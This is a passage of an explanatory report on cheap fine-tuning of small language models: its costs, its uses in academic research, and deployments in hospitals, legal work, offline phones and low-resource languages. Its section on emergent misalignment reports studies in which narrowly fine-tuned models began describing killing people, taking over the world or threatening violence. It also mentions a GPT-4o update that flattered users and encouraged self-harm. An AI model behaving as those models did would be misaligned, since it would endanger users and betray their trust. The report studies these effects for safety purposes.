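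QLoRA also became famous for reporting that Guanaco-65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score when GPT-4 gave both chatbots marks out of ten for their answers to 80 questions. The margin of error was 4.4 points. GPT-4 also gave higher marks to whichever answer came first, so Guanaco's score was 101.9% in one order and 96.7% in the other. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 judged ChatGPT slightly better. Human judges ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight chatbots, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. Their memory measurements are much stronger evidence than the comparison with ChatGPT.

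### When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

LoRA can match full fine-tuning if the dataset is not too large and the adapter covers the right layers. The most systematic evidence comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), for which John Schulman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with ranks from 1 to 512. For every set-up, they tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each adjustment to the model. This mattered because LoRA worked best at a rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, so using the same rate for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

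On two datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, high-rank LoRA improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. Schulman and colleagues attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity. Earlier research on artificial data suggests that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. By that rough measure, the 4.2-million-parameter adapter could hold about 8 million tokens, more than the whole Alpaca dataset but far fewer than the 38.5 billion tokens Google used to make Minerva.

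*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRA on programming and mathematics datasets ranging from about 100,000 prompts with responses to about 20 billion tokens of plain text. Researchers agree that LoRA does worse when fine-tuning starts to resemble the original training, and Schulman and colleagues cite this paper for that point.

The choice of layers to adapt matters even with little data. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which relate tokens to one another, and many developers copied this approach. Schulman and colleagues later found that adapting the other large matrices, which hold most of a model's weights, worked much better. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than one with 240 million parameters applied to those other matrices. Dettmers and colleagues had also needed adapters throughout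 the model to match full fine-tuning. So the set-up with 4.2 million parameters is cheap but usually not the best.

LoRA's performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each update used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this may not matter much in practice.

For reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, probably because the model learns very little from each attempt at a problem. If the only feedback is whether the final answer was right, an attempt provides about one bit of information, however long it is. One experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to store that much information.

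LoRA also reduces computation to about two-thirds of what full fine-tuning takes. Full fine-tuning uses 6 operations per parameter for each token, 2 of which compute the gradients of the weights. LoRA skips nearly all of this gradient computation for the original weights.

Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, so it benefits if customers trust LoRA. But Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the experiments, which makes the claims easier to check. Not every small dataset fits the pattern, though. In one experiment, *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to classify 5,000 news items, a fifth of which had been given the wrong label. LoRA did worse than direct training of the same matrices at every rank, even with as many trained parameters, so having enough parameters doesn't guarantee that LoRA will do as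 well. The experiment adapted only attention matrices in the last six layers and went through the data 20 times, so the result may not apply to the set-up that Thinking Machines recommends.

### What does a run cost in 2026?

A developer can rent a GPU by the hour or pay a company to do the training. On 10 October 2026, the consultancy IntuitionLabs found the H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, listed at $3.99 an hour by the cloud companies Runpod and Lambda, and at $6.88 by Amazon. Runpod had charged $3.29 in August. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes an earlier 40% rise in H100 prices to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to newly funded AI laboratories.

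At $3.99 an hour for an H100, Alpaca's 24 GPU-hours would cost $96, close to the $100 upper limit the Stanford team reported in 2023. The actual cost would be lower because an H100 is faster than the A100s the team used. Most of the savings since then have come from better methods rather than cheaper hardware.

People who fine-tune small models can avoid the steepest price rises by using older or smaller GPUs. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked prices posted by 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest GPUs, but only from $1.35 to $1.60 for GPUs from 2020 to 2023. These trends are rough because the mix of GPUs on offer changed from month to month. Consumer cards cost even less. In September 2026, a Chinese cloud platform offered the RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, for 1.92 yuan (about 27 US cents)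 an hour (SMM, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*). At that price, a 12-hour run like the one that produced Guanaco-33B would cost a little over $3.

Hosted services charge by the token and manage the GPUs for the customer. Tinker, the service from Thinking Machines, raised its price for training Qwen3-8B from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026, according to *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026). At the new price, three passes through the Alpaca dataset would cost about $7. Huynh, who writes for a competing cloud company, estimates that Tinker's prices for small models are two to four times the cost of renting the GPUs directly.

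Together AI, another such service, charges $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA on models of up to 16 billion parameters and $0.54 for full fine-tuning, according to Costbench's *Lamini vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing*. LoRA therefore saves its customers little money, although it produces a much smaller file.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to write all the text it learns from. In January 2026 Tinker charged $0.40 per million tokens for generating text with Qwen3-8B and another $0.40 for training on it, according to a copy of the price list on skills.sh. At those prices, the mathematics experiment with 320,000 attempts would cost about $260 if each attempt ran to 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models write much more. At 8,192 tokens per attempt, the limit Thinking Machines set in a later experiment, the cost would be about $2,100. These are estimates for a single run, and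 a developer still looking for the right settings will need several.

Memory is less of an obstacle. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes using QLoRA to fine-tune a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits the model takes up about 18 GB, which leaves most of an 80 GB GPU free for generating attempts. But the software converts the model from 16-bit weights as it loads, so the machine briefly needs about 80 GB of disk space and ordinary memory.

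Running the finished model can cost more than training it. Costbench lists hosting for a fine-tuned model at $4,700 a month, or about $6.40 an hour, whether or not anyone uses it. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide for the university's researchers, describes a cheaper arrangement, in which they train on a hosted service, download the adapter, and run the model on the university's own computers. This also keeps private data in-house during use. A company with many customised versions of one model can save money by loading a single copy of the original and the adapters on one server.

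### What stays expensive?

Good training data is no cheaper for a smaller model, and poor data can make the model worse. When Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on Self-Instruct, an earlier set of machine-written examples, its MMLU score fell from 46.9% to 33.3%. Adding more data doesn't reliably help. Their 7B chatbot scored 87.0% of ChatGPT's marks when trained on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers, but only 44.8% when trained on 450,000 examples from a collection called FLAN v2. On MMLU, the FLAN v2 version did better, scoring 44.5% against 36.6%. Someone therefore has to choose examples that suit the model's purpose. Costbench estimates the labour of preparing a dataset at $3,000 to $8,000, although it does not explain how it arrived at this range.

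Evaluation is costly for similar reasons. Using GPT-4 as a judge is cheap, but in tests by Dettmers and colleagues, it agreed only weakly with human judges on individual answers. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise patient notes will still need clinicians to read many of the summaries, whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 70 billion. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the clinicians would need to check more than accuracy.

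This work takes skilled people, whose salaries Costbench roughly estimates at $150,000 to $250,000 a year. That range reflects what companies pay, while a university may rely on doctoral students. Even at the lower figure, one year's salary would pay for about 20,000 hosted runs on the Alpaca dataset.

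## What research do small models make possible, and for whom?

Small models let a researcher with one or two GPUs examine a language model's internals, retrain it, and publish the result for others to check. Students and small university groups have used them to study why models become harmful and how they learn to reason. Some of these findings change with model size, though, and most of the work starts from models that a handful of companies chose to release.

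### What hardware do academics have?

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Most of these GPUs were older models with 24 to 80 GB of memory, and only 10% of respondents had access to an H100.

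Low rental prices are of limited help to these researchers, because 85% of them had no budget for cloud computing. Universities tend to buy their hardware instead. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. So most academics can use a model if it fits on the machines their university already owns.

Access was also very uneven. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100s. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the team recruited it through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. They are also more than two years old.

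Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for work such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and 57% analysed existing models. Only 17% trained language models from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters. To find out what was feasible, Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps of several models and calculated how long the full runs would take. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of open models made for research.

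| Model | Four RTX 3090s (24 GB) | Four A100s (80 GB) | Eight A100s (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 77 days | 18 days | 9 days |
| Pythia-2.8B | 485 days | 71 days | 35 days |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,769 days | 170 days | 77 days |

A group with four A100s can train a 1B model from scratch if it is willing to wait, but for a 7B model it needs to start from someone else's weights.

### What can researchers do with the weights?

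Researchers using a hosted model can read its text output and may be able to fine-tune it on the owner's terms. With the weights, they can also record the model's activations (its intermediate results) and change them to see how the answer changes. This takes little hardware. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the activations of three 32B models and reported that a single 80 GB A100 was enough if the user loaded one model at a time.

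Researchers can also choose the training data themselves. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues studied how training on dangerous medical advice affects a model's general behaviour. They used Llama-3.1-8B because OpenAI's fine-tuning service blocked the data. OpenAI's refusal was reasonable, since a company can't easily tell a safety researcher from someone who wants a harmful model, but open weights let both train on such data.

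Finally, a downloaded model stays the same. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone studying the withdrawn version lost access to it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast that rollback with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't recall. That makes a dangerous model harder to deal with, but it also lets researchers repeat an experiment on gpt-oss-120b years from now.

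### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The code worked but had security flaws, such as one that let an attacker run commands on a database. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes described killing people or taking over the world, though the training data contained nothing like that. A copy trained on secure code did not do this. They called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave harmfully in general.

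The effect was real but smaller than the best-known figure, a misalignment rate of about 20%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this rate came from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time.

Outsiders could repeat the experiment through OpenAI's service but could not look inside GPT-4o to find the cause, so many turned to small open models. Tennant and colleagues did their project in one week, at the end of a training course in AI safety research. Training on insecure code barely changed Llama-3.1-8B, but training on 2,752 examples of dangerous medical advice changed it a lot. The model's response to a question about its thoughts on humans and AI described humans as temporary and insignificant. In their tests, the researchers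 also told the model that it was an uncensored AI, which may have made the effect look stronger.

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026), an independent researcher, found baseline emergent misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5% in three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters trained on harmful medical advice. Saxena also cites earlier work that found the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning of a model that small takes about 8 GB of memory plus activations, so a student could study the effect on a gaming PC.

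Because these experiments are cheap, other teams could vary the conditions, and they found that the effect depends heavily on the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that was half ordinary chat. Only one became clearly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code with the same content, and insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

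Earlier studies reported that a little further training on good examples quickly made a misaligned model behave well again. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once they accounted for differences in response length.

### Finding the cause inside a 3B model

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) of Lahore University of Management Sciences looked for the parts of a model that produce the misaligned answers. They used Qwen2.5-3B, which takes up about 6 GB at 16 bits. With LoRA, they fine-tuned one copy on bad medical advice, another on bad financial advice, and a third on bad advice about extreme sports. All three then gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts.

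The model has 36 layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads responsible, Haseeb and Tahir first ran 50 pairs of harmful and harmless answers through each copy and averaged the difference in its activations. This gave them a "direction", a pattern of numbers that separates misaligned text from ordinary text. They then tested 368 heads one at a time, inserting each head's output from a fine-tuned copy into the original model and measuring how far the original's activations moved in that direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

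An attention head can shift the activations without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers also replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned copy's top five heads with those from the original model and counted the misaligned answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Copy trained on | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
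|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads therefore account for much of the misalignment in two of the copies and some of it in the third. The answers remained coherent, so the replacement had not simply broken the model. But this test used only nine prompts, each answered 16 times, and for the medical copy the true reduction could be from about 6 to 27 percentage points. All three copies also came from the same original model, so other models may not rely on similar heads.

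Li and colleagues used the same kind of access to show that models misaligned by different data can have different directions. Earlier research had suggested that the direction was nearly the same whatever the data, which would have let a safety team find it once and remove it from any model. Li and colleagues compared versions of Olmo-3.1-32B on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The medical and financial versions scored 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code versions scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version made it more misaligned, so a tool built on the earlier claim could have made some models worse.

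### A reasoning model from 1,000 examples

Small models have also let academics study how reasoning models work. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, solved harder problems when it spent longer on them, but OpenAI did not publish the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get the same behaviour. The team, mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each one. They dropped badly formatted examples and any question that Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-32B could already answer. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

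Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours. At the 2026 rental price of $3.99 an hour, that comes to $28.

Muennighoff and colleagues then controlled how long the model worked on a problem. They shortened its reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, and lengthened it by replacing that marker with the word "Wait". After "Wait", the model often rechecked its work and sometimes found a mistake.

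| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before fine-tuning | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With "Wait" added | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek's 32B distilled model | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

MATH500, like AIME, tests competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions. The fine-tuning clearly helped. The evidence that adding "Wait" helped is much weaker, since AIME has only 30 problems and the extra reasoning solved two more of them. The gains also levelled off after the team had added the word about six times. Wu (2025) argues in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better scores comes mostly from cutting the reasoning short, which lowers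 the scores. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn through reinforcement learning to use extra reasoning time to do better than they otherwise could.

The $28 also leaves out most of the work. Training on 1,000 random examples gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, while training on all 59,000 gave little improvement. The selection therefore mattered a great deal, and it required a large set of Gemini's answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) links the result to the hypothesis that models learn almost all their abilities in the original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them how to present those abilities. On that view, 1,000 examples were enough because the model had already learned what it needed in the original training, which Alibaba paid for.

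### Who builds on which models?

The broadest evidence on experimentation comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The site held 1.88 million models, including image and speech models. About a million of them had fewer than 200 downloads each and together accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads. Many of these were probably experiments useful only to the people who made them.

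Among the more popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025. Individual users, such as hobbyists and independent developers, gained most of that share, rising from 17% to 39%, while universities stayed at about 9%. Some individuals specialise in converting other people's models. Three groups that mostly repackage models to run efficiently on ordinary computers accounted for over 22% of downloads of models released in the final year. Quantized models rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

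Most people still download very small models. The median size of a downloaded model rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, while a few enormous models raised the average from 827 million to 20.8 billion. The ten most downloaded models of the final year included the very large DeepSeek-R1, but also compressed versions of a 1B Llama and a 0.5B Qwen.

The companies with the most downloads have changed too. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team alone had about 14%, and Meta was no longer among the top ten developers. Researchers also seem to have moved from LLaMA to Qwen. Alpaca and QLoRA built on LLaMA in 2023, while s1 and the Lahore study used Qwen models,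 as did Li and colleagues for four of the six models they tested.

Downloads became less concentrated from 2022 to 2024, as thousands of people began adapting image models, but more concentrated again in 2025 as the Chinese models became popular. All these figures are only a rough guide to how many experiments people run, because a laboratory may download a model once and use it for years. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, ignored models more than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading those.

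### Do the findings hold in larger models?

Companies deploy models far larger than the ones most academics study, so a finding from small models is of limited use if it doesn't hold for larger ones. Some findings do hold, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, which came from models of up to 16 billion parameters and still worked at 70 billion. The team had good reason to extend the rule because the trend across the smaller models was smooth.

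The insecure-code experiment, by contrast, is a warning. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed its effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, mostly between 8 and 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and on secure code, twice, and compared how it completed 240 sentences. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code had the speaker threaten the person with a gun and then shoot.

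Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 were misaligned in both runs. Three others were misaligned in one run, and the remaining seven in neither. A team that had tested only an 8B model would have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite an earlier finding that, among small models, those with a mixture-of-experts design were less vulnerable than dense ones, but both consistently misaligned models use that design.

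Size is only part of the explanation, because even the 3B model in Lahore gave misaligned answers more than a quarter of the time after training on bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% misalignment after training on medical data. The 8B version reached at most 9% on the medical data. So small models seem useful for studying how misalignment works once it appears, but they are a poor guide to which training data will cause it in a large model.

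Small models can also suggest remedies to try on larger ones, but a researcher needs access to the large model to test them. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during training and found that they usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. They couldn't try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service did not give them the intermediate copies. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

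Even an open model may be too large for an academic to test. DeepSeek-V3.1's weights take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each, which is more than four 80 GB GPUs can hold.

### How much do researchers still depend on companies?

Academics who fine-tune models cheaply still depend on large companies. The s1 team started with Alibaba's model, used Google's to generate the reasoning examples, and used Anthropic's Claude to grade and sort the questions. They could not have trained a comparable base model themselves. Training even Llama 3 8B, which is a quarter of the size, would take a machine with eight A100s about 20 years.

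Many of the misalignment studies also rely on hosted models to score the answers. Saxena used GPT-4o, Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and Schreiber and Goldstein used Claude Haiku 4.5. If a company withdraws one of these models, nobody can repeat the scoring exactly, even with the original weights of the model being studied. Another scoring model might well give different results. Schreiber and Goldstein found only moderate agreement between Claude and a GPT model on 100 responses, with a correlation of 0.60. Li and colleagues found almost the same figure when they compared GPT-5.4 with human ratings.

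Companies also decide how much researchers can learn about how a model was trained. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022 but about 40% in 2025. Without that data, researchers can't easily tell whether a model learned a harmful behaviour in its original training or from fine-tuning. Some models are still published with their training data, including the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used OLMo 3 7B to study which fine-tuning examples cause misalignment. Fine-tuning on wrong advice raised the share of misaligned answers from less than 5% to more than 40%.

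If companies stopped releasing weights, researchers could still use the models they had already downloaded and check earlier work. But over time, they would learn less and less from those models about the ones people were actually using.

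## What uses do small models open up outside research?

Outside research, small models are most useful to people who can't send their data to a provider, who lack a reliable connection, or who speak a language that large models handle badly. They also suit narrow tasks that an organisation repeats very often. Fine-tuned small models have matched or beaten large hosted ones on some of these tasks, but they tend to do worse on tasks that need broad knowledge.

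### Hospitals and law offices

Privacy laws in Europe and the United States restrict how hospitals share patient records with outside companies. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (2025) concluded that data protection left German hospitals with only locally run models for this work. A small model can run on a hospital's own server, so the records stay within the hospital.

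In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) tested whether such models are good enough. They fine-tuned eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 60% of 2,083 emergency cases from one clinical database. The models had to rate each case's urgency on a five-level scale and suggest three specialties and three diagnoses. For comparison, the team prompted two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, without worked examples.

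| Task | Best fine-tuned small model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, exact level | 66.0% (Qwen3-4B) | 62.7% |
| Urgency, also accepting one level too urgent | 80.6% (Qwen3-4B) | 82.5% |
| Specialties | 75.2% (Mistral-7B) | 71.0% |
| Diagnoses | 68.8% (Mistral-7B) | 74.4% |

The small models were clearly worse at diagnosis. When only one of three diagnoses had to be correct, the gap grew to ten points, 74.0% against 84.1%. About 1,250 training cases can teach a model how staff usually rate urgency, but they cover only a fraction of the illnesses a patient might have.

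The small models' wins are less certain. The test set had only about 417 cases, so a score near 65% could be off by almost five points in either direction, which is more than their lead on urgency. The table also shows the best of 24 combinations of model and training method. On specialties, Sonnet had written the reference answers from the final diagnoses, so the small models had trained on its labels. Both kinds of model also missed most of the patients at the most urgent level. Of those 33 cases, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B identified eight and Sonnet none.

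Without fine-tuning, small models can do much worse. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) prompted six models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on French records at Lausanne University Hospital. Several could find a planted fact in a long discharge letter almost every time. But when asked to pick out names, dates and other identifying details, the best model had an F1 score of only 0.34 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of real items found. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model, scored 0.94.

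How a task is set up also affects how well a small model does it. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, had models search patient records for 22 complications of surgery. Asking a 4B model about one complication at a time raised its F1 score by 0.26, and fine-tuning it with LoRA added another 0.10. Together these changes raised the score from 0.28 to 0.64 on records from a second hospital, where human experts scored 0.69. An 8B model passed 0.70. However, the second hospital supplied only 102 cases, and asking 22 questions takes more computation than asking one.

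Law offices also handle confidential documents. *A Two-Stage Architecture for NDA Analysis* (Begnini, Vicente and Souza, 2026) describes a system for non-disclosure agreements that runs on a server with one data-centre GPU. Llama-3.1-8B splits each contract into clauses, and a fine-tuned legal version of RoBERTa sorts the clauses into 14 types. Three legal specialists labelled 322 public contracts for the experiment. The sorting step reached an F1 score of 0.85, but this average gives more weight to common types, and nearly half the labels belonged to a catch-all category. The score is therefore a poor guide to performance on the rarer clauses, which a lawyer may care about most.

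### Phones without a connection

About 75,000 women in Nigeria died from maternal causes in 2023, more than a quarter of the world total. Mobile internet there is less reliable in the countryside than in cities. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, John and colleagues (2026) describe an Android assistant they built for the organisation HelpMum Africa. The assistant answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care without an internet connection.

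They compared two ready-made quantized models and fine-tuned neither. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B was faster and used less memory, but Google's Gemma 4 E2B, with about two billion effective parameters, was better at retaining what the user had said earlier. They chose Gemma because a safe answer can depend on a symptom mentioned several messages earlier. Clinicians rated its answers to 150 questions 3.80 out of 4 on average and judged 147 acceptable. On a phone with 6 GB of memory, the median wait for an answer was 14.3 seconds.

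The app can also look up passages in a medically checked library on the phone, but in the team's test this did little to make up for the small model's limited knowledge. Of 74 answers compared with and without the passages, 11 were better with them, 52 were about as good either way, and 11 were worse, four of them because of the retrieved text.

HelpMum's own doctors wrote the 150 questions, and the clinicians rated single written answers. The study is good evidence that a cheap phone can run a useful assistant offline, but it did not measure whether mothers who use the app get better care.

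Health workers in rural Uganda have a similar tool called EaseHealth. According to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural uganda*, Crane AI Labs fine-tuned MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, and runs it on Samsung phones with 8 GB of memory. An answer takes about 40 seconds. The developers do not let the app recommend drug doses. Google wrote this account to promote its own model, so it is better evidence that the app runs than that its advice is sound.

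### Languages that large providers serve poorly

People who have text in a language with few speakers can afford to train a small model on it. This is useful because companies that build models for a worldwide market usually start with the languages that have the most speakers and text. In *IndicParam* (2025), a test that includes the Indian languages Dogri, Bodo and Santali, GPT-5 averaged 45.1% on the languages with the least text and Gemini 2.5 averaged 59.2%. Small models do no better without extra training. On four languages with somewhat more text, such as Nepali and Marathi, the unaltered Llama 3.2 3B scored 27.1% and GPT-5 scored 44.9%.

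Sunbird AI, an organisation in Uganda, adapted Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to most of the country's languages. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station and gathered Bible translations in 28 languages. After cleaning, they had about 750 million characters of text. They trained both models on this text, which took about 64 GPU-hours for the larger one, and then fine-tuned them with LoRA to follow instructions.

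The team tested the models on 100 sentences that professional translators had translated into each of 31 languages. It measured quality with chrF, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the sequences of letters in a model's translation match those in the professional version.

| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Sunflower-32B | 0.435 | 0.357 |
| Sunflower-14B | 0.419 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.408 | 0.301 |
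| GPT-4o | 0.354 | 0.235 |

Sunflower had the best average across both directions in 24 of the 31 languages. Most of this came from the new training, since the unaltered Qwen3-32B averaged 0.192 and Sunflower-32B averaged 0.400. But on school and university questions in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, Sunflower-32B got 41.7% right, while GPT-4o got 64.8%, a figure taken from another study. As with diagnosis in the emergency department, training gave the small model the specialised skill but did not close the gap in knowledge. Volunteers also found that Sunflower sometimes replied in the wrong language and invented facts.

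A cheaper method replaces the books and radio recordings with text generated by a larger model. *Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b to write and translate training text in 54 languages, then fine-tuned a small IBM model for each one, for less than $50 per language. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points on reading comprehension but only 1.9 on general knowledge. The method works only if the larger model can already write the language, so it can't help the communities that large models serve worst.

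### One narrow task, repeated many times

A model that always answers the same question needs only a small part of a general chatbot's abilities, and a few hundred examples may cover most of the cases it will handle. If an organisation runs it often enough, even a small saving on each answer adds up.

One use is extracting data from radiology reports. Radiologists write their findings as ordinary text, so a hospital that wants to count neck fractures has to label thousands of reports. In *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on 1,064 reports from a Toronto hospital and tested it on 7,503 later ones. During training, the model also wrote short summaries of the fractures in each report, and the software used the summary that best matched the experts' labels as an extra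 training example.

Fine-tuning raised the 4B model's F1 score from 0.669 to 0.909. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.913 with prompting alone, but it needs nearly seven times as much computation per token. A fine-tuned 12B model beat both with 0.925. With only 100 training reports, the 4B model reached 0.853. *PVminerLLM* (2026) also found that the differences between model sizes shrank after fine-tuning, in its case on text written by patients.

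The remaining errors still matter. The Toronto team reviewed 30 reports where the model had missed a fracture, and 13 of them described the fracture explicitly. The 27B model is also small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so the study doesn't show how the 4B model compares with the best hosted models.

### When does a small model become cheaper?

Begnini and colleagues reported that splitting an average contract into clauses took 499 tokens of instructions, 3,401 of input and 3,213 of output, or 7,113 in total.

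Suppose a company fine-tunes an 8B model for this task on 322 labelled contracts. Three passes through the data cost about $3 at Tinker's price of $0.44 per million tokens. Labelling the contracts might cost $5,000, which is within the range Costbench gives for preparing a dataset. Renting one older data-centre GPU for a year, at the November 2026 median of $1.60 an hour, adds about $14,000. The first year therefore costs about $19,000, however many contracts the company processes.

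With a large hosted model, the company pays for each token instead. Prices vary widely between models, so the table uses three round figures for the average price of input and output, not any provider's list prices. The last column assumes the company runs its fine-tuned model on a hosted service instead of renting a GPU, at the $0.40 per million tokens that Tinker charged for an 8B model in January 2026.

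| Large model's price per million tokens | Cost per contract | Contracts in the first year to break even, with a rented GPU | Contracts to break even, with a hosted 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 0.3 cents | 6.7 million | never |
| $1 | 0.7 cents | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
| $5 | 3.6 cents | 535,000 | 153,000 |

At 2.7 million contracts a year, the GPU would have to process about 600 tokens a second around the clock, which should be possible if it handles many contracts at once. The rented GPU is expensive mainly because the company pays for it even when it is idle. Staff time could matter more than throughput or idle time. If an engineer on $150,000 a year spends a tenth of her time on the system, the break-even point at $1 rises from 2.7 million contracts to 4.8 million.

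### Are hosted models now too cheap to compete with?

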